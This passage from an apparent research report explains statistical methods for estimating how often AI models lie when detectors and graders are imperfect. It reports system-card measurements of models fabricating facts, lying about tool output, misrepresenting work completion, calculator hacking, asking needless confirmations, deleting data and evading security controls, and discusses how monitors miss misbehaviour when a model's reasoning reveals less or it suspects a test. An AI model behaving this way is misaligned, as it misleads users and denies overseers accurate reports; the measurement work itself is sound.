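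Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this exercise. When Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For the misalignment categories, the error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, but that difference could be due to chance.

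### The same grader marks the forecast and the outcome

The "observed" rates above are also flag rates. The same graders labelled the simulated and real replies, so the comparison tests how well the simulation reproduces real conversations, not how accurate the graders are. If a grader wrongly flags 0.2% of honest replies, both the forecast and the outcome will contain about 200 false flags per 100,000 turns, and the two will still agree closely.

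The three figures for misrepresenting work completion, 256, 281 and 259, illustrate the problem. Figures like these could come from two models that misbehave equally often, or from two models that never misbehave and a grader with a false positive rate of about 0.26%. It is impossible to tell from the forecasts which explanation is correct.

Shared false alarms also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the true rate is 100 per 100,000 and the simulation gives 20, a fivefold error. If the grader catches every case but also raises 100 false alarms per 100,000 in both settings, the flag rates are about 200 and 120, and the error looks like a factor of 1.7.

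A large change in the flag rate is more informative. The grader for lying about tools flagged 65 of every 100,000 turns from GPT-5.2, so its false positive rate there was at most 0.065%. If that limit also holds for GPT-5.4, at least 142 of the 207 turns it flagged per 100,000 were flagged correctly. The limit might not hold if, for example, GPT-5.4 uses tools in ways that are harder to check, but an increase this large is hard to explain by false alarms alone.

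Williams and colleagues acknowledge that accurate rates require accurate graders. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but didn't give error rates for each category. Because the rates are so low, researchers would have to run the grader on about 1,900 honest replies with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that at least half of its flags for fabricated facts are right. For calculator hacking, they would need about 17,000.

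OpenAI says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. That limit comes from the number of conversations, and false alarms probably make the actual limit much higher for most categories. At a rate of one in 200,000, even a grader that caught every case would need a specificity above 99.9995% for most of its flags to be right.

OpenAI has measured GPT-5.2 twice, which provides another check on these numbers. The seven categories in the table add up to 0.91% of turns, or 0.95% with "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The true combined share is lower if some turns have several flags. The earlier monitors flagged 1.6%. The two measurements used different graders, perhaps different categories, and somewhat different traffic, since the later study excluded some conversations,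 including those with file attachments. Even so, the results differ by a factor of at least 1.7, which is larger than the typical error in the forecasts. An interval that counts only sampling error would not cover this difference.

Fabricated facts is the category closest to lying as this report defines it. The grader is supposed to flag a reply if it presents something as true after the model's reasoning has indicated that it isn't. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 0.32%. Lying about tools, at 0.21%, also qualifies when the model has read the tool's output and misstates it. The other large categories are less clearly lying, because a model that says it has finished a task may be wrong, and a model can conceal uncertainty without believing that what it says is false.

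### Forecasts for newer models

OpenAI first included these deception forecasts in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), as a pilot. It used them mainly to check for worrying increases and concluded that very significant increases were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. After the release, flags for lying about tools and for calculator hacking roughly tripled, though from low rates. The pilot used an earlier version of the simulation than the forecasts in the table did, so it may not have predicted the increase in lying about tools.

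OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a higher forecast for fabricated facts than GPT-5.4 had. But OpenAI suspected that some of the flags were false alarms caused by the step that removes users' personal details from conversations, and that this affected the two models differently. Presumably a reply can look invented to the grader when the detail it was based on has been removed. If so, the false positive rate depends on the privacy software as well as the grader and the model, and subtracting one model's flag rate from the other's wouldn't cancel out the false alarms.

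For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real conversations. This should cancel errors that affect both simulations equally. OpenAI forecast that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and misrepresentation of work completion by about 30%. It saw no calculator hacking.

If the graders have the same error rates on both models, false alarms make these reductions look smaller than they are. For example, if half of GPT-5.5's flags for misrepresenting work were false, a 30% reduction in flags would mean a 60% reduction in actual misrepresentation.

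OpenAI used Fisher's exact test to decide which changes were statistically significant. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and OpenAI counted a change as significant if that probability was below 10%. It didn't adjust this threshold for testing several categories, so with nine categories and no real changes, the chance of at least one false positive would be up to about 60%. The test also assumes the grader's labels are correct, so it accounts for sampling error but not grading mistakes.

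The forecast for fabricated facts went up again. OpenAI wasn't very concerned, because the rate was very low and the grader for this category "is known to have lower precision". That is a reasonable argument for not worrying about the level, but low precision alone doesn't explain an increase. If the grader's false positive rate is the same for both models, the increase is real. If it differs, nobody can tell without new labels whether the true rate went up or down. This uncertainty is unfortunate because this category comes closest to measuring lies.

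OpenAI couldn't say whether its GPT-5.5 forecasts had been accurate, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. But when it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error for misaligned behavior was again a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance.

### Coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI also monitors its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The resulting figures cover misaligned behavior in general, such as deleting data or getting around security controls, not just deception. The monitor rates each case's severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

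OpenAI published this monitor's recall on real cases. It ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 internal transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, and the monitor rated them severity 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time.

The 97.6% is less certain than 210 tests would suggest, because there were only 21 different transcripts. A monitor that catches 87% of such cases would catch all 21 in a random sample about one time in twenty. The 97.6% may also be too high. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4, so if the 21 came from that review, cases that the monitor tends to miss had little chance of being included. To imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior, OpenAI removed a category from the monitor's instructions, and fewer than half of the severity-3 cases still got a 3.

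At rates this low, though, false positives are a bigger source of uncertainty than recall. In a simulation of Codex use, the monitor gave severity 3 to 0.01% of the replies from each of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A false positive rate of 0.01% would be enough to produce all of those flags.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a similar comparison of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models completed 54,218 simulated tasks based on employees' real tasks. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as severity 3, a reduction of 53%. The rate at severities 1 and 2, which include most of the deception, fell from 19.46% for Sol to 13.62% for Astra.

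Chance probably doesn't explain the drop from 73 to 34, since a difference of 39 is nearly four standard errors. The monitor certainly raises some false alarms, because OpenAI says that severity 4 has only ever come up as a false positive or in artificial tests. But if false alarms were equally common for both models, they would make the reduction look smaller than it was.

A drop in sensitivity is the more serious worry, because Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. If both models misbehaved equally often, a monitor that caught 98% of Sol's severe cases and 46% of Astra's would produce the same two flag rates.

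This probably doesn't explain most of the reduction at severity 3. The monitor sees the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, so it can detect that the agent deleted someone's cloud storage even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. OpenAI's tests suggest that actions alone are usually enough to reveal highly destructive behavior. The explanation is harder to rule out for the milder categories. A monitor can often detect concealed uncertainty only by comparing what the model wrote privately with what it told the user. If Astra writes down less of its uncertainty, the flag rate will fall whether or not the model has become more candid.

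Astra also seemed to suspect more often that the tasks were tests. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it thought it was being tested, although the check relies on Astra writing its suspicions down.

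## How do fresh labels from real traffic help?

OpenAI's flag rates are hard to correct because the detectors' error rates on real conversations are unknown. A developer can avoid this problem by having reviewers label a random sample of those conversations. The estimate then doesn't depend on error rates from staged tests. A detector can still help, but only by making each label more informative.

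### A plain random sample

In the simplest design, which needs no detector, reviewers read 1,000 random replies, and the share they label as lies is the estimate. If 1% of replies are lies, they will find about ten, and the 95% interval will be about ±0.62 percentage points.

Random sampling works better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when lies are rare. In the running example, the correction needed about 4,900 labelled honest replies to estimate the lie rate to within half its value when 1% of replies were lies, and 490,000 when 0.1% were. A random sample needs about 1,500 labelled replies in the first case and 15,000 in the second. There are no false alarms to subtract, so for a given sample size the uncertainty shrinks as lies become rarer.

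If reviewers find no lies in n random replies, the 95% upper limit on the lie rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the lie rate is π, the chance that the sample contains no lies is (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/n. Finding no lies in 1,000 replies is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%. It is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, because at that rate 37% of such samples would contain no lies. Showing that a model lies in fewer than one in 100,000 replies would take about 300,000 labels.

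Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. Reviewers can miss lies too, and if they recognize only half of the lies they read, the upper limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged replies separately

In the running example, flagged replies contain 80% of the lies, but a random sample of 1,000 replies includes only about 28 flagged ones. Reviewers can learn more by labelling extra flagged replies, as long as they also label some unflagged ones. Epidemiologists call this two-phase sampling. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* describes it as giving everyone a cheap, imperfect test and then giving some of them an accurate but expensive one.

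Let q be the precision and m the share of unflagged replies that are lies. Then

π = p·q + (1 − p)·m

In the running example, this is 0.0278 × 0.288 + 0.9722 × 0.0021 = 0.008 + 0.002 = 1%. Reviewers measure q and m on the target traffic, so the formula works even if the detector performs badly there.

The unflagged replies hold only 0.2 of the 1.0 percentage points, but they cause most of the uncertainty. If reviewers label 1,000 replies of each kind, they will find about 288 lies among the flagged replies and about two among the unflagged ones. They could easily have found none or four instead, and each one moves the estimate by about 0.1 points. With n_f labelled flagged replies, n_u labelled unflagged ones and a precisely known flag rate, the variance is

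p²·q(1 − q)/n_f + (1 − p)²·m(1 − m)/n_u

With 1,000 labels of each kind, the second term is 92% of the total. If reviewers can label only 1,000 replies altogether, an even split gives an interval of about ±0.40 points. The best split, 222 flagged and 778 unflagged, gives ±0.35. A plain random sample would need about 3,100 labels to give an interval that narrow.

A detector that catches only 5% of lies in real use ruined the Rogan–Gladen estimate earlier, but it does much less harm here. Reviewers who label 778 unflagged replies would find seven or eight lies. Their estimate would still average about 1%, though the interval would widen to ±0.68 points.

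The standard interval can still mislead when reviewers find no lies among the unflagged replies, which happens in about one in five samples with the best split. The formula then sets m to exactly zero and typically gives an interval of about 0.6% to 1.0%, which ends just below the true rate. The upper end should be considerably higher because, by the rule of three, finding no lies in 778 unflagged replies is compatible with a lie rate of up to 0.39% among all unflagged replies.

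Researchers can also use more than two groups. *Study protocol* describes a planned survey of autism on acute mental health wards. Each patient's probability of being selected for a full assessment depends on their questionnaire score, and the researchers then weight the results to represent all patients. Reviewers could likewise label a larger share of the replies that score just below the detector's threshold than of those with very low scores.

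### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a random labelled sample with a detector's output on a much larger unlabelled one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the detector. If L is the share of lies in the labelled sample, F the share of that sample that the detector flags, and p the flag rate in the large sample, the estimate is

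π̂ = L + (p − F)

The term in brackets corrects for labelling too many or too few flagged replies by chance. Suppose 13 of 1,000 labelled replies are lies and 35 are flagged, while the detector flags 2.78% of all replies. The estimated lie rate is 1.3% from the labels alone and 1.3 + (2.78 − 3.5) = 0.58% with PPI.

The true rate is 1%, so PPI has overcorrected. The labelled sample has about seven more flags than expected, and PPI removes a lie for each of them. But only 29% of flags are lies, so seven extra flags suggest about two extra lies. The tuned version, from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

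π̂ = L + λ(p − F)

Setting λ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. For yes-or-no labels and a very large unlabelled sample, the best value of λ is q − m, the share of lies among flagged replies minus the share among unflagged replies. Here that is 0.286, which gives an estimate of 1.3 − 0.286 × 0.72 = 1.09%.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows when plain PPI gives a less precise estimate than the labels alone. For a lie detector, this happens when q − m is below one half, which is roughly when most flags are false alarms. That is normal when lies are rare, so plain PPI will often be a poor choice.

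The table compares 95% intervals, assuming 1,000 labels, unlimited unlabelled conversations and a true lie rate of 1%. The second detector is the high-threshold one from earlier.

| Method | Se 0.80, Sp 0.98 | Se 0.50, Sp 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random labels | ±1.15 | ±0.73 |
| PPI | ±0.91 | ±0.48 |
| Random labels alone | ±0.62 | ±0.62 |
| PPI++ | ±0.54 | ±0.47 |
| Flagged and unflagged separately, best split | ±0.35 | ±0.45 |

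PPI++ is nearly the same as measuring q and m on a random sample and putting them into the formula for separate labelling. Separate labelling does better with the first detector because reviewers label 222 flagged replies instead of about 28.

The best threshold therefore depends on the design. A high threshold suits PPI++ because it raises few false alarms, but it leaves half of the lies among the unflagged replies, where reviewers must read about 200 replies to find one lie. When reviewers label flagged and unflagged replies separately, they can remove false alarms with little effort, so a lower threshold that catches more lies is better.

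### When the detector doesn't help

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ intervals improve on intervals from labels alone only when there are enough labels, although Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic say that PPI++ intervals "always improve" on them. Researchers have to estimate λ from the same small labelled sample, and a bad estimate adds noise. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between flags and true labels exceeds about 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels.

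When lies are rare, researchers need more labels than this rule suggests. In the running example, the correlation is 0.47, so the bell-curve rule would require only seven labels. But few of the labeled examples are lies, so λ is hard to estimate. Mani and colleagues' exact formula puts the break-even point at about 310 labels for cross-fitting, in which researchers choose λ on half of the labels, estimate the rate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Without cross-fitting, the intervals tend to be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, 95% intervals computed without it contained the true value only 87% of the time.

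Intervals can also be much too narrow if researchers treat related items as independent. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested PPI++ on broadcast frames, which resemble other frames from the same broadcast. The ordinary intervals contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the resemblance contained it 93% to 95% of the time in every setting but one, which had few labelled broadcasts. The same problem would arise with several replies from one conversation.

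Chen and colleagues compared PPI with the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random labels. They proved that, in large samples, PPI has lower variance for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ has even lower variance. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.60, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The true share ranged from 10% to 90%, so the simulations didn't cover rare lies.

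They also tested the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of chatbots had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But by the textbook formula, the few dozen labels alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision.

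The comparison also leaves out the main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is that its labels don't have to come from real traffic. PPI would fail badly on a typical validation set. If half the labelled replies were lies, the detector in the running example would flag 41% of them, and the PPI estimate would be 50 + (2.78 − 41) = 11.8%. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 1% from the same labels, provided the detector's error rates were the same on real traffic.

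### Limits on the judge's errors

Another approach estimates the lie rate and the detector's error rates together. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start from the likelihood, the probability of the observed counts for given values of π, Se and Sp. Suppose the labelled sample has a flagged lies, b missed lies, c false alarms and d unflagged honest replies, and the unlabelled sample has f flagged and u unflagged replies. The log-likelihood is

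a·log(π·Se) + b·log(π(1 − Se)) + c·log((1 − π)(1 − Sp)) + d·log((1 − π)Sp) + f·log(p) + u·log(1 − p)

where p is the flag rate that π, Se and Sp imply. Choosing the three values that maximize this expression is about as precise as PPI++ in large samples. With few labels, though, chance can push the estimated error rates to implausible values. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each error rate to a plausible range and maximize the likelihood within it.

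The ranges are 75% Bayesian credible intervals calculated from the labelled sample. If the detector flags 20 of the 990 honest replies and eight of the ten lies in a random sample of 1,000 labelled replies, the range is about 1.6% to 2.7% for the false positive rate and about 60% to 90% for the sensitivity. More labels give narrower ranges.

Restricting each error rate to a range reduces the variance of the estimate but can bias it if the range excludes the true value. Shen and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which researchers fix both error rates at slightly wrong values. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, mistakes about the false positive rate matter most when lies are rare. The bias remains as the sample grows, so the restriction helps most when labels are scarce.

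In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is equivalent to an interval about 5% narrower. A version that grouped replies by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The improvement over PPI++ is modest, and the method still needs random labels from the target traffic. If researchers took the limits from staged lies instead, they would again have to assume that error rates carry over to the target traffic.

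### Sampling by predicted risk

A detector's scores can also determine how likely reviewers are to see each reply. High-scoring replies get a higher chance of selection, and each one counts for less in the estimate. If the chance of picking reply i on each draw is sᵢ, there are N replies in total, and yᵢ is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from k draws is

π̂ = (1/k) Σ yᵢ / (N·sᵢ)

A lie that was ten times as likely as average to be picked for labeling counts as a tenth of a lie. The estimate is unbiased even if the detector's scores are poor, as long as every reply has some chance of being picked.

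Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate from one week to the next.

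A language model does most of the labelling, which costs about 95% less than human review. Pinterest checks the model against items labelled by policy experts and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but they prefer to publish the uncorrected figure and track the labeller's error rates separately. The published figure is therefore still a flag rate, though from a more accurate detector than the risk scores. When violations are very rare, even a small false positive rate could account for much of the published figure. False positives on low-risk items inflate it especially, because those items get the most weight.

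Risk-based sampling can also produce misleadingly narrow intervals. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested it on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, 95% intervals from three risk-guided methods contained the true rate 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling.

The likely reason is that the fraud model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. A sample that misses all such cases gives too low an estimate and no indication of how much the estimate could vary. The same could easily happen with lies that a detector confidently scores as honest, such as the spontaneous deceptive replies that one probe almost never flagged. Giving every reply a reasonable minimum chance of selection helps, but the fraud tests already did this by spreading half of the selection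 probability evenly, so reviewers would also need enough labels to find several of these lies.

### What fresh labels still require

All of these designs assume that the reviewers are right. If 1% of replies are lies, reviewers who recognize 90% of lies and mistake 0.5% of honest replies for lies will label about 1.4% of replies as lies, and every design above will converge on that figure. Judging what a model believed is even harder in real conversations than in staged tests, so reviewers will do best with lies that contradict something on record, such as a tool's output.

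Reviewers will also be unable to classify some replies. If they find ten lies in 1,000 random replies and can't classify another 50, the share of lies in the sample could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. Leaving out the undecided replies assumes that lies are as common among them as among the rest, which is unlikely if subtle lies are the hardest to judge. When Song and colleagues made the chance of getting a label depend on the true answer, every method they tested gave biased estimates, including using the labels alone.

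Developers also need new labels for each model and period, because q and m change with the lie rate even if the detector's error rates stay the same. If the lie rate in the running example halves to 0.5%, the flag rate falls to 2.39%, and reusing the old q and m gives an estimate of 0.89%. With 1,000 new labels for each model and the best split, the estimated difference would be 0.5 ± 0.43 points, just enough to detect the improvement.

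Finally, to label real traffic, someone has to read private conversations and often the model's private reasoning too. Outside researchers usually can't see either, though developers can. Asking users for permission would help with privacy, but it would bias the sample if people who agree use the model differently from those who refuse. Removing personal details before review would also help, but it can cause false alarms, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-5.5.

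## What can be estimated without reliable labels?

Fresh labels help only if reviewers can tell which replies are lies, and for many replies they can't, because they don't know what the model believed. Researchers then can't measure the detector's error rates on real traffic, but they may still know roughly how large those rates could be, which narrows the range of possible lie rates.

### Ranges instead of estimates

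In April 2020, health authorities had tested very few people for the coronavirus, and nobody knew how accurate the tests were. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) argued that single figures based on poorly justified assumptions were misguided. They instead reported every infection rate consistent with assumptions they found credible. For Illinois on April 6, the rates ranged from 0.1% to 51.7%. A range this wide doesn't help much with policy, but narrowing it would have required assumptions that few people had reason to believe.

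The same approach works for a lie detector. Researchers choose a range for the sensitivity and another for the specificity, then report every lie rate that the two ranges allow. For a detector that does better than chance, the corrected rate falls as the assumed sensitivity rises and increases with the assumed specificity, so two calculations are enough. Suppose the flag rate is 2.78%, the sensitivity is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the specificity is between 0.975 and 0.985. Then

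lowest lie rate = (0.0278 + 0.975 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.975 − 1) = 0.0028 / 0.875 = 0.32%

highest lie rate = (0.0278 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.985 − 1) = 0.0128 / 0.485 = 2.6%

The table shows how the limits depend on what researchers are willing to assume.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Possible lie rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.89% to 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.975 to 0.985 | 0.36% to 1.6% |
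| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.975 to 0.985 | 0.32% to 2.6% |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.975 to 0.985 | 0.32% to 37% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Unknown | 0% to 5.6% |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | Unknown | 0% to 56% |

Lowering the minimum sensitivity to 0.05 raises the upper limit to 37% and leaves the lower limit unchanged. A minimum that low is plausible, since one probe flagged only 2% to 9% of spontaneous deceptive replies. With this flag rate, the upper limit depends mostly on the sensitivity. We can conclude that the model lies at all only if we are certain that the specificity is above 97.22%, because otherwise the lower limit falls to zero.

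Unlike a confidence interval, the range between these limits is no more likely to hold the true rate near its middle than near its ends, and it won't narrow with more conversations.

Ranges for sensitivity and specificity can also show whether one model lies less than another. Suppose the detector flags 3.56% of an old model's replies and 2.78% of a new one's, with sensitivity between 0.5 and 0.9 and specificity between 0.975 and 0.985. If the detector has the same error rates on both models, the new model lies less by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. If the error rates can differ between the models, the old model's lie rate is between 1.2% and 4.2% and the new one's is between 0.32% and 2.6%. These ranges overlap, so the new model could lie more.

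Estimates depend on which quantities researchers assume ranges for. Manski and Molinari assumed that no positive results were false and that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative were infected. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that this assumption partly determines the answer in advance. Whatever the test results, the lower limit on the share of tested people who were infected could not fall below 10%, and the upper limit could not fall below 40%. If 10% of tests were positive, the assumption would imply that the test caught only 22% to 53% of infected people, which Stoye considered far too low.

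Stoye put the range on sensitivity instead, and noted that the Rogan–Gladen formula extends the method to tests with false positives. A developer studying lies should also assume a range for sensitivity, the share of lies the detector flags, rather than for the share of unflagged replies that are lies. Assuming that, say, 0.1% to 0.5% of unflagged replies are lies would rule out a model that never lies before anyone looked at the data.

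The calculation above ignores sampling error. In *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, Toulis (2020) accounts for it by testing every combination of prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate and keeping those the data don't reject. For the Santa Clara survey, the data don't rule out a false positive rate high enough to explain all 50 positives, so the estimated prevalence ranges from 0% to 2%. If the false positive rate was near 0.5%, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.5%. For New York State, where infection was much more common, the same method gave 13% to 17%.

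### When a detector flags nothing

A flag rate of zero is weak evidence that a model rarely lies if the detector's sensitivity could be very low. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scores the agent's conversations, and an automatic check decides whether each one passes. In one batch of tests, the check passed all 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. In this system, typical defects include imaginary items in the customer's cart and orders that fail to go through after the customer confirms them. These are faults rather than lies, but counting lies with an imperfect detector poses the same problem.

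With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (Sp − 1)/J, which is zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero flag rate can't put any limit on the true rate without independent data from people. That is too strong if researchers know that the sensitivity is at least some minimum. By the rule of three, finding no flags in n conversations is compatible with a flag rate of up to about 3/n, so the true rate could be as high as

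3 / (n·Se)

With 100 conversations, the limit is about 4% if the detector catches 80% of cases, 15% if it catches 20%, and 60% if it catches 5%. With 100,000 conversations, the limit would be 0.06% even if the detector caught only 5% of cases.

But the limit disappears if the sensitivity might be zero, and for the ordering agent it was zero by design. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. It didn't use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check passed all 220. J is zero for defects like these, so no amount of data would help.

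Before trusting a zero, developers should put some known lies through the whole system and check whether they appear in the final count. This test measures sensitivity only to the kinds of lies they planted. OpenAI's forecast of no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 is better evidence than the zero for the ordering agent, because OpenAI's graders had flagged that behavior in earlier models.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate what the true rate of faulty conversations would be if a check with low sensitivity did flag some. If the check flagged 10% of conversations and caught 18% to 22% of the faulty ones, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, for specificities from 0.95 to 1. This is only an illustration, because nobody had measured the specificity, and the 18% to 22% is the share of recurring problems that the system caught, not the share of faulty conversations.

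### Two detectors and two populations

Comparing the labels of two imperfect reviewers can help estimate how many defects each missed, even without an answer key. Zhang and colleagues had two people separately label 80 conversations. The first found defects in 15 and the second in 9, including 8 that the first had also found. Assuming that neither raised false alarms and that they missed defects independently, the second reviewer caught about 8/15, or 53%, of all the faulty conversations. There would then be about 9/0.53 ≈ 17 faulty conversations in total, one more than the 16 the reviewers found between them.

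Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to drop that assumption by applying two tests to two populations. Epidemiologists call this a latent-class model, because nobody observes the class that each person belongs to. Suppose two lie detectors examine the same replies. If their errors are independent, then in each population

P(both flag) = π·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

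P(only the first flags) = π·Se₁·(1 − Se₂) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)·Sp₂

P(only the second flags) = π·(1 − Se₁)·Se₂ + (1 − π)·Sp₁·(1 − Sp₂)

The four shares add up to 1, so the share that neither detector flags follows from the other three. One population therefore provides three equations for five unknowns: the lie rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. If the detectors have the same error rates in a second population, it adds three equations but only one unknown, its own lie rate, for a total of six equations and six unknowns. The two lie rates must also differ, or the second population adds no information.

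The equations still have two solutions, because swapping the names "lie" and "honest" produces the same flags. Researchers choose between the two solutions by assuming a detector does better than chance.

Hui and Walter's own example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, called Mantoux and Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
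| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

The estimated prevalence is 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The model estimates that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%, with false positive rates of 0.7% and 1.6%, respectively. The estimated miss rates are close to those found in 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, where Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

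A developer could try the same method with a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor, but finding two suitable populations would be harder. Instructing a model to lie would produce a population with more lies, but they would be lies of a different kind, and the detectors' sensitivities would probably change. Two topics or two groups of users might work better, if the model tells the same kinds of lies in both.

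### Shared blind spots

Multiplying terms in those equations, such as Se₁·Se₂, is valid only if one detector missing a lie doesn't affect the chance that the other misses it too. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but lie detectors may well all tend to miss the same lies.

Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies, of which 600 are obvious and 400 subtle. Each of two detectors catches 90% of the obvious lies and 5% of the subtle ones, and neither raises false alarms. Each flags 560 lies, including about 487 that both flag. The Hui–Walter method would give a catch rate of 487/560 = 87% for each detector, when the real rate is 56%, and a total of about 644 lies instead of 1,000. The fit would be perfect because the method solves six equations for six unknowns, which leaves no extra data for checking its assumptions.

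Shared false alarms cause the opposite error. Suppose a model never lies, and two detectors each flag 90% of its fiction and nothing else. If fiction makes up 2% of replies in one population and 10% in the other, the method will give lie rates of 2% and 10%. These are correct estimates of the hidden class that both detectors flag, which is fiction rather than lies.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) explains why latent class models usually make tests look more accurate than they are. The hidden class is whatever best explains the agreement among the tests, so the tests match it more closely than they match the truth.

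In one of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a D, an F or another failing grade. According to the university's records, 26% of those who had received a D or F didn't admit it on the first question. A latent-class model that used only the three answers estimated this rate at 2%. The Rogan–Gladen formula implies that about 60% of the graduates had received such a grade if it uses the error rates from the records, and 45% if it uses the model's. Presumably people who hid or forgot a bad grade on one question usually did so on the others, so the model classified their consistent denials as true.

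The estimated prevalence can be biased upward or downward. In Spencer's example of three hearing tests, the latent-class model estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42%. It also estimated the first test's false positive rate at 13%, when the true rate was 40%.

Repeated judgments by the same LLM aren't independent tests either. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the half of the benchmark's data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent-class model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data set. Its 95% intervals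 for the false positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

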